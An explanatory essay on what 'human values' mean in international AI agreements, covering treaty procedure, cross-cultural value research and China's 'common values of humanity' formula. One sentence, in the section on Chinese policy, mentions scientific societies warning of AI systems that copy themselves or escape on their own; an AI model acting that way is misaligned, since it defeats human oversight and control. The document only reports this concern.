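# Human Values in International AI Agreements: Common Values, Human Rights and Joint Governance

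## How values get into international AI agreements

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) set out how governments want people to build and use the technology. They range from conference declarations to treaties, and many call for AI to follow "human values", "common values" or "shared values". Governments that disagree about much else have endorsed these phrases, which raises the question of what they agreed to.

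Two speeches from July 2026 show how much the meaning of "values" can differ. On 17 July, Chinese president Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values", according to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Earlier that month, the United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance for all member states in Geneva. The European Union described its own approach as "grounded in international human rights law" in its statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

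Both phrases come from speeches that created no legal duties, so on their own they commit anyone to almost nothing. International human rights law, however, is a body of treaties with numbered articles and a list of parties, so anyone can check what it requires and of whom. "Humanity's common values" alludes to a Chinese government principle that consists of six values, but the ministry's account of Xi's speech does not list them.

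The two speakers were also addressing different questions. Xi was talking about the values of AI itself, while the EU was talking about rules for the people and firms that develop and deploy it. They used nearly equivalent adjectives, with Xi asking for a "people-centered" approach and the EU calling its own "human-centric". Both sides would probably accept either word in a joint text, but using it would settle very little.

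### Value, principle, norm and right

These four words have different meanings, though writers on AI policy often use them interchangeably. A privacy case shows the differences. In a UN staff paper, *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021), Lambert Hogenhout of the UN's information technology office describes how the American company Clearview AI gathered publicly available photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn and other platforms, combined them with facial-recognition software and sold the system to police.

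A **value** is something people think is worth having or protecting. Someone who values privacy, for example, thinks something is lost when a stranger can photograph them in the street and learn their name, even if nothing further happens. Values come in degrees and compete with one another; a person can value privacy and still want the police to find a kidnapper. Hogenhout sorts values into four layers: core values such as human dignity, constitutional values such as the rule of law, the values of particular groups, and personal convictions. He puts privacy in the constitutional layer, though others might not. Choung, David and Seberger (2023) point out in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* that definitions of privacy also vary widely across cultures. So states that affirm privacy as a value all care about something called privacy, but they might still judge Clearview differently.

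A **principle** turns the value into a general instruction, for example that AI developers should respect people's privacy, but doesn't specify what that requires. Clearview could reply that the photographs were already public. Whether that is a good reply depends on how one interprets "respect".

A **norm** is an expectation about conduct that the members of a group mostly follow and hold one another to. It lives in behaviour as much as in wording. If police forces generally refuse to search scraped photographs, and criticise the forces that do, there is a norm against it whether or not anyone has written it down. Norms can also erode. Google's AI policy once included a promise, which Choung and colleagues report, not to use surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The content of that promise depended on what other people accepted: had most governments come round to face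 databases, it would have shrunk without Google changing a word. (Google dropped the promise in 2025.)

A **right** entitles a person to something and puts a duty on someone else. Article 12 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, and Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, makes the same protection binding on the states party to it. The woman in the photograph can therefore complain that her government failed to protect her, and the government owes her an answer. However, defining where a right begins and ends often takes more detailed law. Hogenhout thought that the EU's data protection regulation would clearly cover a database like Clearview's, but found the rules much less clear on profiling people for advertisements.

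### Agreements, laws and models

"Human values" can appear in an agreement between states, a country's own rules, or the training of a model, and the three are easy to confuse.

Agreements between states address governments. Most of those on AI are **soft law**, meaning declarations, principles and recommendations that states endorse but are not legally bound by. National and regional rules apply to companies, and regulators enforce them. The European Union said in Geneva that its AI legislation intervenes only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable", to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

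**Value alignment** means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human values or instructions. Developers do this largely by specifying the behaviour they want, then training the model to give answers that people or other models rate as fitting that specification.

Hogenhout argued in 2021 that AI systems need general values as well as specific constraints. Developers can give a self-driving car a destination and tell it not to kill pedestrians on the way, but each constraint like this deals only with a problem that somebody foresaw. A system that has to handle unpredictable situations needs something more general. In practice, it is mostly the staff of AI companies who choose these values.

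A value stated in the first of these places does not automatically reach the last. Choung and colleagues argue that ethical principles need a governance structure to become practice. In 2019, a Beijing research academy and an expert group of the European Commission each published AI principles that stressed similar values, but Choung and colleagues expected the difference in political systems to affect what became of them. This comparison is also relevant to the July speeches. Xi's sentence is about how models behave, but he spoke it at a diplomatic conference. For it to affect models, a legislature would have to write a rule or a developer would have to change how it trains them.

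### The forums

The texts come from a handful of bodies, which differ a good deal in membership and in power:

- The **OECD** is an organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies; its AI recommendations supplied the material for the principles of the G20, as Choung and colleagues note.
- **UNESCO** is the UN agency for education, science and culture, with 194 member states, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).
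- The **Council of Europe** is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, founded in 1949 and separate from the EU, as Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* explains.
- The **G7** is an informal group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- The **UN General Assembly** gives each of 193 member states one vote, and under the UN Charter it can only make recommendations to them, in the summary of WFUNA (2023), the world federation of UN associations.
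- The **AI summit series** is a run of conferences, each with a different host, that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and whose declarations states may join or decline.
- The **World AI Cooperation Organization** is a new intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai, which China initiated to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, as described in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

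### How a text is made

The General Assembly's procedure is a useful model because the UN has published guides to it. A resolution starts with a sponsor, normally a member state, which writes the first draft and looks for co-sponsors. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, the sponsors own the text, so other delegations can press for changes, but only the sponsors can make them until the Assembly takes up the draft. Writing the first draft is an advantage because it lets the sponsor choose the value words that everyone else then has to argue about. Many resolutions repeat earlier ones with only small changes, so a phrase that gets in once has a fair chance of staying.

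Delegates then bargain over the wording, a process that the United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* describes step by step. The chair takes the committee through a long and contested text passage by passage. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed. If delegates cannot settle a dispute within a reasonable time, they put the words in square brackets, with a slash between rival versions, and move on. An invented example is "Affirming that AI should reflect [the common values of humanity / international human rights law]". At the second reading, the committee returns only to the bracketed text. By then, some delegates no longer mind the wording because they have seen how the rest of the text is developing, and others have reached an agreement outside the meeting. The committee repeats the process until no brackets remain.

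Vague words can easily survive this process. In the invented example, delegates could keep both phrases and join them with "and", or replace both with "human values", which neither camp objects to. The United Nations acknowledges in the same guide that compromise can leave the final language unclear. Translation adds another difficulty because the Assembly works in six official languages. The United Nations (2017) warns in its guidelines that ambiguous wording in the original can lead to different interpretations in the other languages.

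It also matters where a value word appears in a resolution. A resolution opens with a preamble, which gives reasons in clauses that begin with words like "Recalling" or "Affirming". The operative paragraphs state what the body wants done and begin with verbs like "Decides" or "Requests". Drafters try to be precise in the operative part, while the United Nations tolerates some imprecision in the preamble. A mention of privacy in the preamble therefore explains why states are acting, but a request to protect it must appear in an operative paragraph.

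Delegations then adopt the text by consensus or by vote. Consensus means only that no delegation formally objects. The United Nations observes that a government with "considerable objections" may still join a consensus because that is easier than voting in favour. Consensus is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on values than unanimous support would be. Because a single objection can block consensus, every delegation also has something close to a veto, and delegations use that power to extract concessions. The possibility of a vote restrains them, since the majority could then pass its own version without the concessions. The G7 never votes, so this restraint is absent there.

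According to WFUNA, the General Assembly has adopted most of its resolutions since 1975 without a vote. When it does vote, a simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough on most questions, and a recorded vote shows how each state voted. For example, LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Assembly voted in February 2026 to approve the panel despite strong objections from the United States. Under consensus, the US objection would have been enough to block it.

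### Endorsing, signing and ratifying

News reports tend to say that a country "signed" an AI agreement, but they use the word for at least three different acts.

To **endorse** a declaration is to support it politically. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to create binding obligations. A government that endorses a declaration on privacy and then buys a face database exposes itself to criticism but breaks no law by doing so. However, the parties' intent, rather than the title, determines whether a declaration is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is one. Parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states did not originally intend as binding, may since have become customary law.

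In most cases relevant here, a state that **signs** a treaty authenticates the text and shows that it is willing to continue the treaty-making process. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its provisions, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

To **ratify** a treaty is to consent to it as binding law. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation contradicts the treaty's purpose. Ratification by one state may have no immediate effect, because many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have consented.

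The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is an example of this process. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). In mid-2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed Canada, Israel and Japan as signatories that had not ratified. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five because the EU is not a member state of the Council. The Dutch Treaty Database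 also lists a declaration that the EU made with its ratification on how the convention applies to private actors, which is important because private companies build most AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization went through the same stages. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and others, including Brunei, Togo and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese-language report by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. A state could therefore be a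 founding member before ratifying the agreement.

Ratifying an agreement makes its wording legally binding but no clearer. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Shanghai agreement adheres to a "people-centered principle" and aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". After a state ratifies it, somebody still has to decide what counts as fair.

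## What "human values" can mean, and which values people share

A delegate who proposes the words "human values" for an AI text doesn't have to explain which sense they intend. The phrase has at least five:

- **Held by everyone.** Every person has the value, so one sincere exception makes the claim false.
- **Common across cultures.** Most societies teach and praise the value, whatever some of their members think of it.
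- **Justified for everyone.** All people have good reason to hold the value, including those who reject it.
- **In humanity's interest.** The thing benefits humanity as a whole, whether or not anyone cares about it. A smoker can have an interest in quitting without wanting to quit.
- **Officially declared.** Governments have listed the value in their peoples' name. China's "common values of humanity" are human values in at least this sense, though the Chinese government also says that all peoples share them.

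These senses give different answers about particular values. Take the ideas that people owe their parents care and respect, that people should be free to say what they think, and that humanity should avoid extinction:

| Sense | Duty to parents | Free expression | Avoiding extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by everyone | False | False | False |
| Common across cultures | Probably true | Doubtful | Hardly studied |
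| Justified for everyone | Doubtful for neglected children | True if Mill's argument works | Plausible, with dissenters |
| In humanity's interest | Indirectly at most | Usually, with exceptions | True |
| Officially declared | In some regions | In human rights texts | Seldom in so many words |

No value on this list is held by everyone. A woman whose father abandoned her may think she owes him nothing, and plenty of people would like their opponents silenced. Some people even reject the value of human survival. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children so that humanity gradually dies out. A text that refers to values "shared by all people" is therefore almost certainly false if taken literally.

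Duty to parents is much more widely shared across cultures, but that doesn't show that everyone has reason to accept it. If the duty rests on gratitude for what parents did, a daughter whose parents abandoned her has no such reason. Free expression may be the opposite case. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that silencing an opinion harms even the people who disagree with it, because they lose the chance to find out that they were wrong. If Mill was right, even a censor has reason to value free speech, however few societies have practised it. His argument isn't evidence of what people actually believe, so an opinion poll couldn't refute it.

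Avoiding extinction is in humanity's interest almost by definition, even if nobody mentions it in a survey. But this sense of "human values" gives little guidance on other matters, since humanity could survive for a long time under governments that censored everyone. Free speech can help humanity by letting scientists warn of a danger, but it can also do harm if someone publishes instructions for making a pathogen.

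The texts of treaties and declarations show which values governments have declared. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, requires individuals to respect their parents and maintain them in case of need. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains no such duty. Its Article 19 protects free expression, but a government can endorse that article and still jail its critics, so a declaration is weak evidence even of what the governments that endorse it value.

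Carrying out Xi's proposal to shape AI with "humanity's common values" would require knowing which sense of the phrase to use. Anthropologists, philosophers, risk analysts and a government website could each give a different answer. Fieldwork and surveys are mainly evidence about whether values are common across cultures.

### How people in different nations rank values

Psychologists have looked for common values by asking people to rate them. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared answers from 63 nations. Respondents rated the importance of more than fifty values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi then grouped the values into ten types. Benevolence covers being honest, loyal and helpful to people one is close to, and universalism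 covers justice and equality for everyone. Self-direction means thinking and choosing for oneself. The other types are security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power.

The study used three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative groups from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, self-direction and universalism took the next two places, and power ranked last.

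An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations in its set. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two. The median correlation was .92 for the 13 nations, .90 for the teachers and .91 for the students.

The clearest exception was Africa, where the mean correlation was .80 for teachers and .73 for students. All the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same.

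Schwartz and Bardi give two reasons to think that people's ratings on this questionnaire are sincere. The ratings predict behaviour, including voting, cooperation and the choice of a medical specialty, and in Finland and Israel people who try to look good don't rate values as more important. To check whether the ranking depended on which values they had listed, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the list in half twenty times. The two halves gave similar results, with a mean correlation of .82.

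Their samples are a bigger problem. Teachers and students have more schooling than most people, which makes the 13 broader samples important. But the only African sample among those 13 was 249 employed white people in Midrand, South Africa, and it matched the average better than any other sample, at .97. The most representative set therefore left out the people who disagreed most in the teacher and student sets. Schwartz and Bardi also concede that rating abstract words on a numerical scale doesn't suit everyone. Answers in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, were partly unreliable, which may explain some of their distance from the average. The evidence for a common ranking is good for educated people in most regions and much weaker for sub-Saharan Africa.

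### Cooperative morals in 60 societies

Anthropologists' records cover people whom questionnaires would never reach. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) uses these records to test a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

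Curry and colleagues took 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how a people live. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material in the archive and had been studied by a professional ethnographer who knew the language and stayed for more than a year. The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and noted whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the relevant paragraphs separately. The two sets of codes agreed moderately overall but poorly on dividing resources, and the coders settled their differences by discussion.

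Of the 962 resulting moral judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs showed that people in Chuuk valued respect for property.

The coders did not find every value in every society, however:

| Behaviour praised | Societies, out of 60 |
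|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

Many of the gaps are probably due to sparse records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values. The number for dividing resources is low partly because the strict definition excluded general praise for sharing.

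These results support the view that duty to parents is a common value across cultures. Curry and colleagues counted caring for a frail relative as helping kin, and showing respect to parents as deference, and they found no society that condemned either kind of behaviour. They did not look for free expression or concern about human extinction. The closest value to the latter in their scheme is loyalty to one's own group, which includes going to war for it.

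The coding rules made positive results somewhat easier to get. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, so an ethnographer's choice of phrase could add a positive judgment. That might inflate the number of positive judgments, but it would not explain why there was almost no condemnation.

Critics writing in the same journal mostly attacked the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom wondered what could falsify it, given that some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight and some anarchists reject deference. He added that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that moral rules often make people worse off, citing bans on selling kidneys. Curry and colleagues replied that the utilitarians and anarchists are outliers,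 since they had looked for such views in their survey and found none. They expected many rules about sex to prove to serve cooperation, but agreed that this remains to be shown. The dispute does not undermine the main finding, because these seven values can be widespread even if morality contains much else.

The researchers acknowledge that they could record whether a value was present but not how strongly people held it, which is the most important limitation for AI agreements. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others did the reverse. In some, the duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming, while in others the wish to keep the group together outweighed it.

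### The same values in a different order

People can share a set of values and still disagree about which matter most. On the questionnaire that Schwartz and Bardi used, freedom belongs to self-direction and honouring one's parents belongs to conformity. In the average ranking for teachers, self-direction came second and conformity fifth. Teachers in one country could match that average on every other value but rank conformity second and self-direction fifth.

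The usual formula for comparing two rankings is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where n is the number of items and d is how many places each item has moved. In the imaginary country, two of the ten items have moved three places, so Σd² is 9 + 9 = 18 and the result is 1 − 108/990, or about .89. The median for the real teacher samples was .88, so by this measure the imaginary country is slightly more typical than the median sample.

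Suppose that a woman in each country asks an AI model to help her publish a memoir about her father's drinking, and her father begs her not to publish it. If people apply their rankings to the case, most people in the average country will say that the story is hers to tell, while most in the other will say that she should wait until he has died. Both governments could sincerely sign a declaration that affirms freedom and respect for parents, but the developer could not determine from it whether the model should help her.

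In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats such conflicts as part of what values are, since people in all cultures recognise the ten types and the types conflict with one another. Values also conflict within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct answer.

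### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) made people choose between values and applied the results directly to AI. In an online game, players chose what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. In one scenario, the brakes fail and the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

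Players worldwide showed especially strong preferences for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. All else being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Nearly half a million players also filled in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues examined six traits, including sex, income and religiosity, and found that none reversed any preference.

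Countries differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters, which they called Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing women and physically fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preference for the young was weaker in more collectivist cultures, which Awad and colleagues connect to the respect that such cultures give older people.

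Popular preferences can also conflict with official values. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn officials to expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children, though they do not argue that the public should overrule the commission.

The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues admit this but note that the clusters match cultural groupings from earlier research. The more serious objection is that the game never let players say that the car should ignore who the victims were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simpler version with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them that third option. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7%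 saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

According to *How morally egalitarian are we?*, an article in the science magazine Cosmos, the Moral Machine team replied that the result depended on the wording. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds better than "kill children and elderly people indiscriminately", although the car would do the same thing. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, they openly described the third option as the car deciding whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted it to ignore gender. However, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law.

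The team also released data from sliders that let players state their preferences directly, and these data pointed to a significant preference for unequal treatment. But the sliders started from positions that reflected each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where players left them. Neither side has shown that people have one settled view that would appear in every format. A government that wanted AI to follow its citizens' values would get different answers depending on how it asked them.

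### Are values converging?

The World Values Survey, an international research programme that has questioned people in repeated waves since 1981, suggests that countries' values have grown further apart, so a common text may not become easier to agree on over time. Across the 76 countries that took part at least twice, answers diverged on 27 of the 40 values questions asked in all seven waves. The pattern holds among the 18 countries that took part at least five times, so newcomers to the survey do not explain it. Most of the divergence took place in the earlier waves.

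The gap grew most on tolerance and obedience. Between the first and last waves, the spread of national averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. But countries within the same region became more alike.

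This is compatible with the high correlations that Schwartz and Bardi found. They asked people about broad guiding principles, whereas many of the widest gaps came from questions about whether specific conduct, such as divorce or euthanasia, is acceptable. An Australian and a Pakistani could both rank family loyalty near the top of their values and still disagree about divorce.

Researchers dispute whether such national scores are comparable. The usual test checks whether a set of questions measures the same thing in each country. In 2021, the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued that failing this test proves little and makes little practical difference. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues defended the test in a reply, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*.

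The dispute is partly about how the answers relate to the value being measured. One view is that an underlying attitude produces the answers, as flu produces a cough and a fever, so they should correlate in similar ways everywhere. Welzel's group argues that the answers together make up the value, as prices make up a price index, and so need not correlate. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this argument contains conceptual and statistical errors. If they are right, comparisons that combine several questions into one score are the most doubtful. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from a single question, so they avoid that problem, though "obedience" may not mean quite the same thing in both countries.

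### What AI ethics documents have in common

The people who write AI principles mostly use broad words, on which agreement comes easily. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, researchers and other bodies, and sorted their contents into eleven principles:

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
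| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document. Human survival and duty to parents are not on the list, and free expression would at most fall under "freedom and autonomy", which also covers consent and choice.

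The categories are broad, which makes the agreement look greater than it is. "Justice and fairness" includes diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision, so two documents could both count towards the 68 without having any requirement in common. Curry and colleagues, by contrast, defined fairness so narrowly that they found it in only nine societies. Neither number measures how many people care about fairness in the ordinary sense.

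The documents differed even on what transparency, the most popular principle, required. Some called for developers to publish their source code, while others called for them to disclose how they use data, what their systems cannot do or who is responsible for those systems. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm, but a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, whereas companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A company could therefore endorse transparency and still oppose letting an outsider inspect its system.

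The documents also came from a small part of the world. American and British bodies issued 34 of the 84. No African or South American country had a document of its own, so those regions were represented only through international organisations.

Coverage had improved a little by 2022, when *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 100 documents and websites published between 2016 and 2022. Tidjon and Khomh searched for words such as "fair" and "transparent", and transparency was again the most common principle. Of the 521 mentions they counted in 29 countries, 167 came from the United States, 27 from China and 20 from Chile, Colombia and South Africa combined. Readers can't tell from these counts how each country understands the words. An earlier survey by Fjeld and colleagues, as Tidjon and Khomh describe it, sorted principles by theme and by the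 kind of organisation that issued them.

The South African document in their collection, from the think tank Research ICT Africa, recommended that Africans define African values for AI and align AI frameworks with them. The think tank evidently did not think that the existing lists already represented African values.

More recent work on building AI systems has not produced a common list either. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 publications on aligning AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. It divides values into three levels: universal human values, the values of a nation or industry, and those of a particular organisation. Higher levels are supposed to constrain lower ones, so a hospital's rules for its AI system would have to respect national values, which would have to respect universal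 ones. But Zeng and colleagues say that no unified value framework exists, because cultures and uses differ too much.

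## China's "common values of humanity" principle

The common values of humanity are peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Xi Jinping listed these values in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2015, *Working Together to Forge a New Partnership of Win-win Cooperation* (2015). In the official translation, he called them "common values of all mankind", with "equity" in place of fairness. He also called them goals of the United Nations and said the world was far from achieving them. He was describing what peoples want, so a country could share the values without yet living up to them.

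Xi next turned to sovereignty, saying that countries should treat each other as equals, stay out of one another's internal affairs and respect each country's right to choose its own social system. He also described consultation as "an important form of democracy" that governments should practise in international affairs. In this part of the speech, "democracy" referred to small states having a say alongside big ones, not to competition between parties.

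The English wording has changed since then. A later version of the speech, China Daily's *A New Partnership of Mutual Benefit and a Community of Shared Future* (2021), uses "common values of humanity" and replaces "equity" with "fairness". He Yin's *China firmly promotes common values of humanity* (2025), written for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, quotes the same sentence with "equality" instead. These words don't always mean the same thing. For example, a teacher who spends extra time with pupils who have fallen behind treats the class fairly but not equally.

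### How the phrase entered AI policy

Chinese AI policy began with vaguer wording. In June 2019, a national committee of experts wrote that AI development "should conform to human values, ethics, and morality" but did not name those values (*Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, 2019, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project).

In September 2021, the same committee published ethical norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. Under Article 3, they are to "abide by shared human values", respect human rights and "comply with national or regional ethics", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). CSET notes that the committee did not specify how to enforce the norms or any punishment for breaking them.

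The list itself appeared in October 2023 in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China proposed that countries "align AI development with humanity's common values" and named all six. It also proposed that anyone providing AI products to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese text, unlike the English, adds that providers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. China also opposed using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". It was still promoting the Initiative in November 2025, when it submitted the text to a UN commission (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme*, 2025).

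In April 2026, 16 scientific societies wrote in the China Association for Science and Technology's *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance* (2026) that "we should abide by humanity's common values". In the same sentence, they called for respect for countries' different social systems. Despite the word "global" in the title, all 16 are affiliates of the Chinese association, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). The societies wrote for researchers and were more specific about dangers than about values, naming AI systems that copy themselves or escape on their own.

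Three months later, in Shanghai, Xi called for shaping the values of AI with "humanity's common values". Neither the ministry's summary nor the full text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), lists the six values. In the sentence before this call, Xi said that AI should not erode "the diversity of world civilizations or the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". His call concerned the values of AI itself, whereas the four earlier texts were about how people develop and use AI. Xi did not describe how anyone would give a model these values.

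The Chinese wording shows more clearly than the English which texts refer to the list:

| Text | Chinese phrase | Literal meaning | Six values named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 principles | 人类的价值观 | Humanity's values | No |
| 2021 norms | 人类共同价值观 | Humanity's common values | No |
| 2023 Initiative | 全人类共同价值 | All humanity's common values | Yes |
| April 2026 initiative | 全人类共同价值 | All humanity's common values | No |
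| July 2026 speech | 全人类共同价值 | All humanity's common values | No |

The last three texts use the same seven-character official formula, so Xi could refer to the list in July without repeating it. The wording of the 2021 norms is close, but the committee left out the character for "all" and used a word that means someone's outlook on values. It may have meant the six values, or only something like them. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an English version from an archive of AI policies, has "the common values of humankind", so the difference is lost in English.

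Translation also affects how the texts seem to treat rights. In DigiChina's version, the 2019 committee calls for "respecting human rights", but the Chinese original says 人类权益, "humanity's rights and interests". The foreign ministry translated the same words as "the rights and interests of humanity" in 2023. A human right belongs to an individual, who can assert it against the majority, whereas a government could use the interests of humanity as a whole to justify sacrificing that individual. The 2021 norms do use the ordinary Chinese term for human rights.

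In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, officially explained Xi's sentence at a meeting in Xi'an. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) said that AI "should not reflect the civilization of one region" and should respect every country's sovereignty and cultural diversity. His explanation rules some things out, but a developer would still not know what peace or justice requires of a chatbot.

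The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), does not contain the phrase "common values of humanity". It mentions "human values" once, in a paragraph about jobs, and calls for respect for different social systems. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference. A chair normally writes such a statement, so China could probably have included its phrase, but it may have judged that other participants would accept "human values" more easily.

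### Common values and universal values

Chinese theorists use "common" in deliberate contrast to "universal". In 2013, two years before Xi's UN speech, a party directive known as Document No. 9 warned officials against "universal values", constitutional democracy and civil society. *Decoding China Dictionary* (Bandurski, Drinhausen and colleagues, 2025) describes the directive as part of a longer effort. Party leaders blamed liberal ideas for the student protests of 1989, and from the early 1990s they set up research institutes to give words like "democracy" and "human rights" Chinese meanings that would not threaten the party, rather than simply ban the words.

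Wang Tingyou, a professor at Renmin University's Academy of Marxism, contrasts universal values with common values in the Wilson Center's *Chinese Values vs. Western Values*. He says universal values are accepted by everyone, apply everywhere and never change, while common values are "relative, evaluative, and changing", and people around the world interpret them differently. Unlike the official list, his examples of common values include the rule of law but not fairness or justice.

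Wang's description makes universal values easy to reject, since no value is held by everyone. But a universalist only needs to claim that a value is justified for everyone, including people who don't hold it.

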